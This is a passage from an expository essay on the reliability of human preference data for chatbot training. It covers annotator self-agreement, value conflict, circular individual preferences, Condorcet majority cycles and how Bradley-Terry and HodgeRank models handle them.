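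Several explanations are consistent with people giving the same answer twice 68% of the time. Leaving ties aside, everyone could have a firm preference but report the wrong one 20% of the time. Alternatively, 36% of the preferences could be completely firm, with people choosing at random for the rest. Asking everyone four times would hardly help distinguish these two explanations, since all four answers would match in 41% of cases under the first and 44% under the second.

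The study can't measure lasting disagreement either. Participants judged replies to their own questions, based on their own personal details, so the study has no rate of disagreement between participants to compare with the 32% of repeat judgments that changed.

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) measured how often annotators agreed with themselves and with each other, although for labels instead of preferences. Sixteen crowdworkers labeled 200 short texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, then labeled them again two weeks later. The four tasks were to spot offensive language, judge sentiment, decide whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), and decide whether a word refers to something (anaphora). On average, people agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time and with each other 66.7% of the time.

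We can apply the subtraction to these figures. The gap between the two rates of disagreement, divided by the rate between strangers, gives the share of disagreement that lasted over the two weeks:

| Task | Strangers disagree | One annotator contradicts herself | Lasting share of disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive language | 31.7% | 25.6% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 36.4% | 30.8% | 15% |
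| Entailment | 41.4% | 27.4% | 34% |
| Anaphora | 23.8% | 19.5% | 18% |
| All four | 33.3% | 25.8% | 23% |

By this estimate, more than three quarters of the disagreement between annotators was of a kind that also occurs within one person, so most of it was not diversity of opinion. The lasting share was highest for entailment, supposedly an objective task, and not for offensive language or sentiment, where one might expect people's outlooks to matter more. The sample is small, and the result may not hold for preferences between chatbot replies.

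Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two rates to classify individual texts. A text would be subjective if people agreed with themselves but not with each other, and ambiguous or difficult if they agreed with neither themselves nor each other. To test this, two researchers read the texts and labelled them subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels were not significantly related to the agreement rates. But the two researchers agreed poorly with each other, hardly better than chance on anaphora, so the test may have failed because the labels were unreliable.

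A researcher who doesn't repeat questions may remove the wrong annotators. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, one of six annotators agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56), and the researchers dropped that annotator's judgements. Both a careless annotator and a careful one with unusual preferences would produce this pattern.

### Repeating a whole ranking

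A researcher can also ask for the same ranking several times. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) had GPT-4 rank seven responses to each of 2,714 prompts five times, with the responses in a different random order each time. Only 8.4% of top-ranked responses came top in all five rankings, and 20.2% of bottom-ranked ones came bottom in all five. Every ranking was transitive, so a single ranking per prompt would not have revealed the inconsistency.

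Devine then scored each prompt with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for rankings with no overall agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and trained chatbots on the more consistent prompts. In five of six languages, a chatbot trained on the most consistent half did at least as well as one trained on all the prompts. If the five rankings came from five people, W would measure agreement between them, and the same filter could do harm because it would remove the prompts on which their preferences differed. W is calculated the same way in both cases, so a dataset has to record who made each ranking for anyone to know which kind of agreement W measures.

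Repeated rankings can show that an annotator is unstable, but not whether her preferences are circular. Suppose she prefers F to S, S to N, and N to F. Over three sessions she might submit F, S, N, then S, N, F, then N, F, S. An annotator without circular preferences could submit the same three rankings if she changed her mind between sessions. Three different people could also submit them, and a dataset that doesn't identify annotators wouldn't show the difference. A better test would be to ask her to compare each pair separately, twice, because a real circle should appear both times.

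### Remembered answers

Memory is a problem for all of these methods. An annotator who recognises a question may repeat her earlier answer to seem consistent or save effort. Saravanan and colleagues assume that her two answers are independent once we know her leaning, and memory breaks that assumption. Suppose everyone is equally likely to choose F or S, but people remember and repeat 40% of their answers. They will contradict themselves only 30% of the time, while two different annotators will still disagree 50% of the time. The formula then gives a τ of 0.4, even though there is no lasting disagreement.

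This is a practical worry because many studies give annotators little time to forget their earlier answers. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Fifteen of those didn't give enough information to work out the interval between rounds, and in most of the others annotators repeated the questions in the same session. Two of the papers compared different intervals, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month. In both, annotators became less consistent as the interval grew.

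Either fading memory or changes of opinion would explain that result. Researchers can mistake passing moods and remembered answers for lasting preferences when the interval is short, and real changes of opinion for noise when it is long. They could learn more by repeating some questions after a few days and others after a month, hiding the earlier answers and swapping the order of the two responses.

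Memory can make annotators look more consistent than they are, so it does not weaken the evidence that they are inconsistent. If some of the people who repeated comparisons after three days remembered their choices, their real consistency was below 68%. The same applies to the 74.2% after two weeks and the 74.5% that Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, found for hate speech over a similar period. Memory is a bigger problem for claims of lasting disagreement, because it widens the gap between how often annotators agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other.

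When a person repeats a task months later, and memory should matter little, the changes in their answers may still not be random. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story, then did it again months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but changed many of the labels. The labels mostly came in the same sequence as before, but started one step earlier or later. This is one reader on an unusual task, but it shows how a single change in interpretation can alter many answers at once, which a count of changed labels would treat as separate mistakes.

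## Can conflict among one person's values look like inconsistency?

An annotator may contradict herself because her values conflict, like the devout annotator who wavers between the comforting but presumptuous religious reply (F) and the neutral one (N). Counting contradictions can't distinguish her from an inattentive annotator, although she may have thought harder about the choice than anyone else.

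### Values without a common scale

Isaiah Berlin argued in the lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that people pursue several ultimate ends, such as liberty and equality, which conflict and cannot be reduced to one another. Even a good choice between them sacrifices something of value. A person with conflicting values can still give stable answers, though, if she weighs those values the same way every time.

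In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls two options incomparable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. The usual argument that such options exist is the small-improvement argument. Suppose the annotator can't say whether F or N is better. If they were equal, any improvement to F would make it better than N. A researcher then fixes a clumsy phrase in F to produce F+. The annotator prefers F+ to F but still can't choose between F+ and N, so F and N were not equal.

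Ruth Chang accepts this argument but thinks such options can still be compared. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang considers whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems to be, and making Mozart slightly more creative wouldn't make him more creative than Michelangelo. Chang then imagines a dreadful sculptor, clearly less creative than Mozart, and a series of slightly better sculptors ending with Michelangelo. Mozart is comparable with the first sculptor, and Chang doubts that one small improvement could ever turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Since neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative, Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation, being on a par.

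Others hold that all values can be traded off on one scale. Donald Regan defended the comparability of all valuable things in *Value, Comparability, and Choice* (1997). On this view, the annotator just doesn't know which reply is better, and fixing a phrase adds less value than her margin of error. People also trade such values all the time, as when they accept a more dangerous job for higher pay. And someone without an exchange rate between values can lose out. She might swap F+ for N, and then N for F, because neither swap seems to make things worse, and end up with F, which she likes less than F+. Defenders of incomparability answer that she can avoid this by remembering where she started, and that having to choose doesn't prove she had an exchange rate.

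The two sides make different predictions about an undecided annotator. More time and information should help her decide if she lacks knowledge, but may not if the replies are incomparable or on a par. We can't tell which is true from a single forced choice.

### Circles from several criteria

Several values can also produce circular preferences, if a person prefers whatever wins on most of them. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, reported an experiment in which 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time:

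| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth. A student who chooses whichever option wins on more criteria will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Seventeen of the 62 students had these circular preferences, and none had the reverse. May took such results as evidence that many people's preferences do not fit, even approximately, a utility function, which gives each option a single value.

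The majority preferences also formed a cycle. X beat Y by 39 to 23, Y beat Z by 57 to 5, and Z beat X by 33 to 29. The 17 students caused this cycle. Among the other 45, Y beat X by 23 to 22 and X beat Z by 29 to 16, so there was no cycle.

Each student made each choice only once, however, so the circles could also have arisen by chance. If the students had no fixed preferences and answered the three questions independently, with the same chances as the group as a whole, we would expect about 19 of the 62 to choose in this circle (0.63 × 0.92 × 0.53 × 62), slightly more than the 17 who did.

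*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) dealt with this problem by repeating the questions. It also describes a different way for circular preferences to arise, in which people ignore small differences on one dimension but not large ones. The annotator in an earlier example who picks the warmer reply unless it is much longer follows such a rule.

Tversky used five gambles. Gamble *a* paid $5.00 with a chance of 7 in 24, and each later gamble paid 25 cents less but won slightly more often, up to *e*, which paid $4.00 with a chance of 11 in 24. Participants saw the chances only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. From 18 Harvard students, Tversky picked the eight who seemed most likely to make circular choices and had them compare every pair 20 times over five weeks. Between neighbouring gambles, the first student usually took the higher payoff,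 choosing *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%. Yet the student chose *a* over *e* only 15% of the time, which made these preferences circular. For six of the eight, the most frequent choices formed a circle, and for five of them Tversky's test rejected chance as the explanation.

Circular preferences were less common when the gambles' chances of winning were further apart. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the gaps.

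In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants who differed in intellect, emotional stability and social skills. The 15 students whom Tversky selected made circular choices in 31% of triads, and none of them had noticed. When shown the circles, one said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere," but called the rule reasonable when Tversky explained it. Asking an annotator whether her circular choices were a mistake may therefore not show whether they were.

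Tversky also proved that such circles can arise even when a person ignores no differences. Suppose she compares two options one dimension at a time, turns each difference into an advantage for one option, and adds up the advantages. With three or more dimensions, her preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if each advantage is proportional to the difference, so that twice the difference always counts twice as much. Otherwise, some set of options will produce a circle. Counting how many criteria each option wins breaks this condition because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one, and ignoring small differences breaks it too.

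A model with one score per response can't represent any of these circles. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each response several numbers instead. In the simplest version, response A has the coordinates (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), and the log-odds that A wins are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

If a₂ and b₂ are both 1, this is a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. But if three responses are spaced evenly around a circle, each beats the next, which makes a cycle. In tests, the full model fitted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing. A good fit doesn't show whether a cycle came from one person's conflicting values or from a divided group, because the model would fit both equally well.

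### Preferences that change without running in a circle

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that most evidence of circular preferences, including Tversky's, shows only that preferences change. Their example is a professor who always picks the nearest of three meeting places but teaches in a different building each day. On any one day she could rank the places by distance, but her choices over a term can form a circle. An annotator's choices among F, N and the secular reply (S) might form a circle in the same way if she imagined a different grieving user each time.

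Changing preferences can't explain every pattern, though. Suppose she picks F over S 90% of the time and S over N 90% of the time. At most 10% of her rankings put S above F, and at most 10% put N above S, so at least 80% put F above N. In general, transitive but changing preferences require that

P(F over S) + P(S over N) − P(F over N) ≤ 1

Five gambles give 20 limits of this kind, and Tversky's first student broke six of them. For instance, the student chose *a* over *d* 45% of the time and *d* over *e* 85% of the time, so the student should have chosen *a* over *e* at least 30% of the time, but did so only 15% of the time. But with only 20 repeats per pair, chance could easily have caused all six violations (p = 0.34). Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation for only one of the eight students.

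They then ran their own version with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, 23 satisfied every limit exactly and only two violated them significantly, both from the same student. The test was sensitive enough to detect about 77% of simulated violations. They also reanalysed 107 sets of choices pooled across people, including May's, and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

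Stable circles look rare in these results, but the test can't detect an annotator who alternates evenly between one circle and its reverse. She would choose each reply half the time in every pair, and so pass. Detecting her requires looking at which answers she gave together in each round, as Birnbaum did with lotteries designed to cause circles. Birnbaum found circles in both directions, so the two results don't contradict each other. I think people can be led into circular preferences, but circles are a poor default explanation for inconsistent choices. Conflicting values more often show up as wavering, with comfort mattering more on some days and presumption on others.

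The same idea can explain some circular choices by language models. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models make repeated forced choices about moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and radioactive half-lives. In nearly every case, a single ranking with independent errors could not explain the choices. A mixture of up to five transitive rankings usually predicted new comparisons at least as well, and often better. On moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 to 4.9 across models.

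But it covered the same range for city populations, which have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the one with the most weight. This difference reflects confusion about Denver rather than a conflict of values, so finding several rankings in a model's choices isn't evidence of several values. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors shared between comparisons could produce the same pattern.

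### Priorities that concern a whole policy

Some values apply only to several replies considered together. Suppose an annotator wants a chatbot to treat users of all religions alike. Whether it should offer a Christian user a religious reply then depends on what it offers Muslim and Jewish users, which a comparison of F and S for one user leaves out.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows how such a value can disappear from the data. In a version of its example, someone must give each of two equally good items to Ann or Ben. She puts 90% of the weight on equality and 10% on favouring Ann, who is family. When a researcher asks only about the first item, equality favours Ann if Ben gets the second item, and Ben if Ann gets it. These considerations cancel, so she picks Ann because of her small preference for family. She picks Ann for the second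 item for the same reason.

An algorithm that learns from these answers will infer that Ann should get both items. But by the person's own weights, giving both to Ann scores 0.10 out of 1, while splitting them scores 0.95.

Flanigan and Si prove that more comparisons can't correct this. When a priority cancels out exactly, its weight isn't identifiable, because changing the weight affects only how noisy the person's answers seem. When it doesn't quite cancel out, someone who wants Ann to get slightly more than half of everything may choose Ann every time and seem to want Ben to get nothing.

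The proof assumes that people weigh equally every policy that might apply elsewhere. Real annotators may instead have a particular policy in mind. An annotator who believes chatbots nearly always give secular replies might choose F to compensate. Her answers would then reveal something about equality, but only to a researcher who knew what she believed.

Longer rankings don't solve the problem, because all the responses in a candidate set answer the same prompt. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words and then using comparisons to estimate how much each one matters. They haven't yet tried this with real people. The written reasons in the Community Alignment dataset could be a starting point, but annotators were explaining single choices and may not have mentioned priorities that span many conversations.

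### Conflict and indifference

Even when every value applies to single replies, a forced choice hides how the annotator reached it. Flanigan and Si's model adds up the considerations on each side separately. If the total is small, the person is indifferent. If the total is large but the two sides nearly balance, she is in conflict. With made-up numbers for the devout annotator:

| Comparison | For the first | For the second | Total | Difference | State |
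| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F and N | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| F and a near copy of F | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Indifference |
| F and a rude reply | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.55 | Prefers F |

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so it treats the first two comparisons almost identically. But the comparisons mean different things to the company. The annotator doesn't mind which near copy the chatbot uses, but she seriously objects to both F and N.

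People do seem to experience such conflict. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three decisions about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard, and eight did so in at least two decisions.

Flanigan and Si then simulated 40 people choosing between candidates with five features, each person giving the features different weights. An algorithm tried to learn the weights from forced choices, assuming that the Bradley-Terry model was true. When the simulated people were undecided, they settled the matter in one of three ways:

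| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Went by their most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The loss is how much worse the algorithm's choices were than the best available ones, as a share of the gap between the best and worst. It was small on average but large in the worst case. The algorithm's estimates of the weights were also off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, which matters to anyone who wants to know what people value and not just what they would choose.

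Letting people say they were undecided made learning much faster. In one typical setting, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. The error was 0.16 with forced choices, even though those simulated people answered exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and 0.34 when the algorithm discarded undecided answers. Undecided answers help because they show that the two sides nearly balance, whereas forced answers to the same questions are close to random. Forced choices did better only when people were undecided about almost everything. Asking people whether they were indifferent or in conflict barely changed the speed of learning.

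However, the simulated people reported their indecision accurately. Real annotators might choose "undecided" to save effort, which Flanigan and Si acknowledge could reduce the benefit. The algorithm also picked the most useful questions as it went along, which most annotation projects don't do.

### What ties and partial rankings preserve

A strict ranking of four responses requires the annotator to choose within all six pairs, even those she would otherwise leave undecided. Seeing all four together may help her settle on one way of weighing comfort against presumption, but the ranking wouldn't show that she might have weighed them differently an hour later. In Regenwetter and colleagues' terms, a ranking is one sample of her changing preferences. For tests of transitivity, they recommend letting people report indifference instead of forcing them to choose.

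Allowing ties would preserve indifference but not conflict. Suppose the candidate set contains F, the slightly improved F+, and N, and the annotator can't decide between N and either of the others. If she records this by tying N with F and N with F+, then F and F+ must also be tied, although she clearly prefers F+. A partial ranking avoids this by letting her place F+ above F and leave N unplaced:

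| Responses | Strict rankings | Rankings with ties | Partial rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| 4 | 24 | 75 | 219 |

With three responses, all six partial rankings that ties can't express have this form, with one response above another and the third unplaced. Including a slightly improved version of one response can therefore help distinguish indifference from conflict. An annotator who is indifferent between F and N should prefer F+ to N, while one who is torn between them may remain undecided. An annotator may also be undecided because she can't judge the replies precisely, so it would be worth giving her more time and asking again.

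Statistical models that allow ties can still get this case wrong. Roger Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley-Terry model gives responses with scores a and b the following chance of a tie, where t sets how common ties are:

P(tie) = t√(ab) / (a + b + t√(ab))

Ties are most likely when the scores are close. If F and N both score 1 and t is 2, the model predicts a tie half the time. But if F+ scores 1.05, the model also predicts a tie between F and F+ about half the time, even though the annotator always prefers F+. Giving each response a single score can't explain why she hesitates between F and N but not between F and F+.

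Datasets also need to distinguish pairs that an annotator couldn't rank from pairs that the annotator wasn't asked to compare. When someone picks a favourite from four responses, the order of the other three is missing only because the annotator wasn't asked for it. A project that needs complete rankings could first let annotators leave responses unplaced, then ask them to place those responses as best they can. This would produce complete rankings and a record of which placements were forced.

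## What does it show when the group's majority preferences form a cycle?

If three annotators rank the religious (F), secular (S) and neutral (N) replies in the orders shown below, their majority preferences form a cycle, even though each annotator is transitive. In the table, which follows an example in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), +1 means that an annotator prefers the first reply in the pair and −1 that she prefers the second:

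| Annotator's ranking | F against S | S against N | N against F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F, S, N | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| S, N, F | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| N, F, S | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Each annotator disagrees with just one of the three majority preferences, and the other two annotators outvote her on it. No ranking of the three replies agrees with all three majorities. This is known as Condorcet's paradox. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) credits the Marquis de Condorcet with first pointing out this problem with majority rule, in 1785.

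### Consistent people can produce any pattern

In 1953 David McGarvey proved that voters with transitive rankings can produce any pattern of majorities. His proof makes A beat B by adding two voters. One ranks A first, B second and everything else below them in some order. The other ranks everything else in the reverse order, followed by A and then B. The two voters cancel out on every pair except A and B, where A gains two votes. Repeating this for every pair produces the desired pattern with at most n(n − 1) voters for n responses. For the cycle among F, S and N, this method uses six voters, two copies of Condorcet's three.

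A majority cycle on its own is therefore not evidence that anyone's preferences are circular, though it doesn't rule that out. In May's experiment on choosing marriage partners, the group's cycle disappeared when the 17 students whose own choices were circular were excluded.

### What the size of the majorities shows

McGarvey's theorem concerns only which response wins each comparison, not by how much. But the sizes of the majorities can sometimes prove that some people have circular preferences, even if each annotator compared only one pair.

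Consider the statements "F over S", "S over N" and "N over F". A transitive person can't agree with all three, because they form a circle. She can't reject all three either, because that would be the reverse circle. She must agree with one or two of them, so in any group of transitive people

1 ≤ P(F over S) + P(S over N) + P(N over F) ≤ 2

Regenwetter and colleagues used the same limit, written differently, to test one person's changing preferences. In Condorcet's example, each majority is two thirds, so the three sum to exactly the limit of 2. If each majority were 75%, the sum would be 2.25. A person whose own preferences form the same cycle agrees with all three majority statements, and anyone else agrees with at most two. If a share c of the population has these circular preferences, the sum can be at most 3c + 2(1 − c), or 2 + c. A sum of 2.25 therefore requires at least a quarter of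 the population to have them.

May's results also break the limit, but only slightly. The three majorities were 39, 57 and 33 of the 62 students, a total of 129. Transitive students could have produced at most 124, so at least five students must have chosen in a circle. The actual number was 17, which May could count only because he had kept each student's answers together. If everyone chooses as those students apparently did, by counting criteria, the majorities have no upper limit below 100%. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves this for a model in which three criteria vote on each comparison.

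The argument assumes that the annotators who judged each pair came from the same population, which a project can ensure by assigning pairs at random. Otherwise, if religious annotators compared F with S, secular ones compared S with N, and people who dislike both kinds of advice compared N with F, all three majorities could be 100% even though no annotator had circular preferences. Careless mistakes can also create a violation if they are concentrated in one pair. If they are equally common in every pair, they can only hide a violation, because they pull the sum towards 1.5.

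Sampling error can also push the sum above the limit. With 100 annotators per pair and majorities of 75%, the standard error of the sum is about 0.075, so a sum of 2.25 is well above the limit. With 25 per pair, the standard error doubles, and the same sum could plausibly be due to chance.

A sum below 2 proves very little about whether individual annotators' preferences are circular. If all three majorities are 60%, all the annotators could have transitive preferences, or all could have circular ones, with 60% following the cycle in one direction and 40% in the other.

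With six or more responses, checking every set of three is no longer enough. Dridi proved in 1980 that for up to five responses, pair counts that respect the limit for every set of three could always have come from transitive people. In a counterexample with six, the responses form three couples, A₁ and B₁, A₂ and B₂, A₃ and B₃. People split evenly between the two responses in each couple, between any two As and between any two Bs, but everyone prefers each B to the As in the other two couples. Every set of three respects the limit. But a person who prefers A₁ to B₁ and A₂ to B₂ has circular preferences, because she also prefers B₁ to A₂ and B₂ to A₁. A transitive person can therefore prefer the A in at most one couple, so the shares who prefer the A in each couple can't add up to more than 100%, but here they add up to 150%. A computer can catch such cases by checking whether any mixture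 of the 720 possible rankings reproduces the pair counts.

### Finding the camps behind a cycle

Here are three more populations of 100 people. In each, 60 people prefer F to S, 60 prefer S to N, and 60 prefer N to F:

| Preferences | Population 3 | Population 4 | Population 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F, S, N | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| S, N, F | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| N, F, S | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| N, S, F | 20 | 0 | 0 |
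| F, N, S | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Circle: F over S, S over N, N over F | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| The reverse circle | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The pair counts are the same for all three replies, so they can't show which replies divide people most, but rankings can. In population 3, 40 people rank F first and 40 rank it last, and the same is true of N, while only 20 rank S first and 20 rank it last. In population 4, the divisive replies are F and S. A company asking whether its users were split over religion or over the bland neutral reply would get opposite answers from the two populations.

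Rankings would misrepresent population 5, though. Each person would have to break her circle somewhere to submit a ranking. If people did this at random, the 60 would divide evenly among Condorcet's three rankings and the 40 among the other three. The rankings would still contain a majority cycle, with majorities of about 53%, but it would seem to come from six groups of people with transitive preferences.

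### How often cycles should occur by chance

With three annotators and three responses, there are 6³, or 216, ways to assign rankings. A cycle occurs only if the annotators hold Condorcet's three rankings or the three reverse ones, each in any of six orders. That makes 12 cases, or 5.6%. As the number of annotators grows, the probability approaches

1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%

This assumes that everyone draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (2023) simulated this assumption, and also an alternative in which every way of dividing the group among the rankings is equally likely:

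| Voters and assumption | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options | 6 options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, equally likely rankings | 5.5% | 17.1% | 32.6% | 48.9% |
| 10,000, equally likely rankings | 9.2% | 27.4% | 48.9% | 68.6% |
| 10,000, equally likely divisions | 6.3% | 24.1% | 46.7% | 67.1% |

(The 9.2% is slightly above the theoretical 8.8%, apparently because some patterns with tied majorities count as violations.)

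Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows, because there are more sets of three that could form one. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that with at least three annotators and n responses, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches 1 as n grows. This holds when all rankings are equally likely, and also when they are drawn from the Plackett-Luce model with scores between two fixed positive limits. The result is about increasing the number of responses, but Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite it as if cycles became certain with more annotators.

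The difference matters because under the Plackett-Luce model the underlying population has no cycle. The response with the higher score wins each pair, and the majorities in a large enough sample will match this. With the earlier scores of 0.6 for F, 0.3 for S and 0.1 for N, three annotators whose rankings are drawn from the model produce a majority cycle about 1.5% of the time. With 100 annotators, the chance is less than one in a million. But as more responses are added within a fixed range of scores, many of the scores become nearly equal, and a small panel's majority preferences will form cycles among some of those responses.

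When all rankings are equally likely, every pair of responses is exactly tied in the population, so any majority in a sample is due to chance. With 10,000 annotators, the average majority would be only about 50.4%. A cycle among these majorities would accurately describe the sample, but another 10,000 annotators would probably not reproduce it.

The format affects how often these accidental cycles occur. If F, S and N are equally popular and separate groups compare each pair, the three majorities are like independent coin tosses and form a cycle 25% of the time, however large the groups are. If the same people rank all three, a cycle forms at most 8.8% of the time for any odd number of people. A researcher who finds a cycle in anonymous pairs should therefore check that its majorities are too large to be due to chance. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026)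 presents a test of whether majorities for A over B and for B over C always come with a majority for A over C.

A cycle may also not matter to the final choice. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote.

### Why cycles are rarer in elections

Real voters produce fewer cycles than these models predict. In a 2014 survey of the literature, Van Deemen counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%. That rate is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that contains a cycle. Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman found cycles in only 0.7% of 883 three-candidate contests drawn from real ranked ballots.

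Sets with more options also have fewer cycles than random rankings would produce. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) examined 354 sets of majority preferences without ties from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and found cycles in 60. The library mixes elections with film ratings, sushi rankings and Formula 1 results, in which the "voters" are races, so this share isn't an estimate for any one kind of group.

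The usual explanation for the absence of cycles is that people often judge options along a shared dimension. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles can't occur among an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Voters can disagree completely about the best point, as long as they agree on the order of the options along the line.

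For the grieving user's replies, the natural line runs from religious (F) through neutral (N) to secular (S). Preferences are single-peaked on this line if nobody ranks N last. If that holds and a majority prefers S to N, everyone in that majority must rank the replies S, N, F, because any other ranking with S above N puts N last. The same majority therefore prefers S to F, so S beats both other replies and there can be no cycle. The same argument applies if a majority prefers F to N. In Condorcet's example, each of the three replies is somebody's last choice, so the preferences aren't single-peaked on any ordering of the replies.

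Single-peaked preferences prevent cycles, but a group can also avoid a cycle without them. Population 1 from the earlier comparison is single-peaked, because nobody ranks the neutral reply last. Population 2 isn't, because each reply is ranked last by somebody. Yet both populations have the same pair counts, and N wins in both. Only the rankings can show whether a group has no cycle because its members see the options in a shared way or by coincidence.

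Chatbot replies differ in warmth, length, accuracy and much else, so annotators are less likely to judge them along one shared dimension than voters are to judge candidates from left to right. Cycles become common when the criteria for ranking are unrelated. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures of AI models, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, as voters on which model was best. In 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle among three models. This rate is high partly because the search covered every combination of three measures and many combinations of models. The voters were also measures rather than people, but annotators who each care mainly about a different quality could disagree in the same way.

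### Measuring how cyclic the data are

A tiny change in one narrow majority can create or remove a cycle. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) proposed a graded measure, HodgeRank, in place of a yes-or-no test. It uses least squares to find the scores whose differences best match the observed margins, and treats the remainder as cyclic.

We can do the calculation by hand for populations 1 and 2, in which 65% prefer N to S, 60% prefer S to F, and 40% prefer F to N. The margins, in percentage points, are 30, 20 and −20. If differences between scores explained them perfectly, they would add up to zero round the circle. They add up to 30, so the cyclic part is a third of that, or 10, in each pair:

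| Pair | Margin | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N over S | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| S over F | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| F over N | −20 | −30 | 10 |

The consistent part corresponds to scores of 16.7 for N, −3.3 for S and −13.3 for F. We measure the size of each part by adding up the squares of its margins. The cyclic part accounts for 300 of the total of 1,700, or 18%. For populations 3, 4 and 5, where every margin round the circle is 20, the cyclic part accounts for the whole total and the three scores are equal.

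Populations 1 and 2 have a cyclic part but no majority cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) stresses the distinction between the two. With three responses, a majority cycle appears only when the cyclic part exceeds the consistent gap between the best and worst responses. In our example, the cyclic part would have to exceed 30 points, not 10.

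The result also depends on the scale used to measure preferences. Bradley-Terry scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 produce margins of 33.3, 50 and −71.4 points for F over S, S over N and N over F. These add up to 11.9, which suggests a small cyclic part even though the preferences fit the model exactly. In log-odds, the same preferences are log 2, log 3 and −log 6, which add up to zero. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this sum is zero for every set of three responses if and only if the Bradley-Terry model holds. Log-odds are therefore better for testing that model, while margins are easier to interpret as votes.

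The cyclic part can vary in more ways as the number of responses grows. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that n responses have n(n − 1)/2 pair counts, but scores supply only n − 1 free numbers. The rest belong to the cyclic part, which has one free number for three responses, three for four, and 28 for nine.

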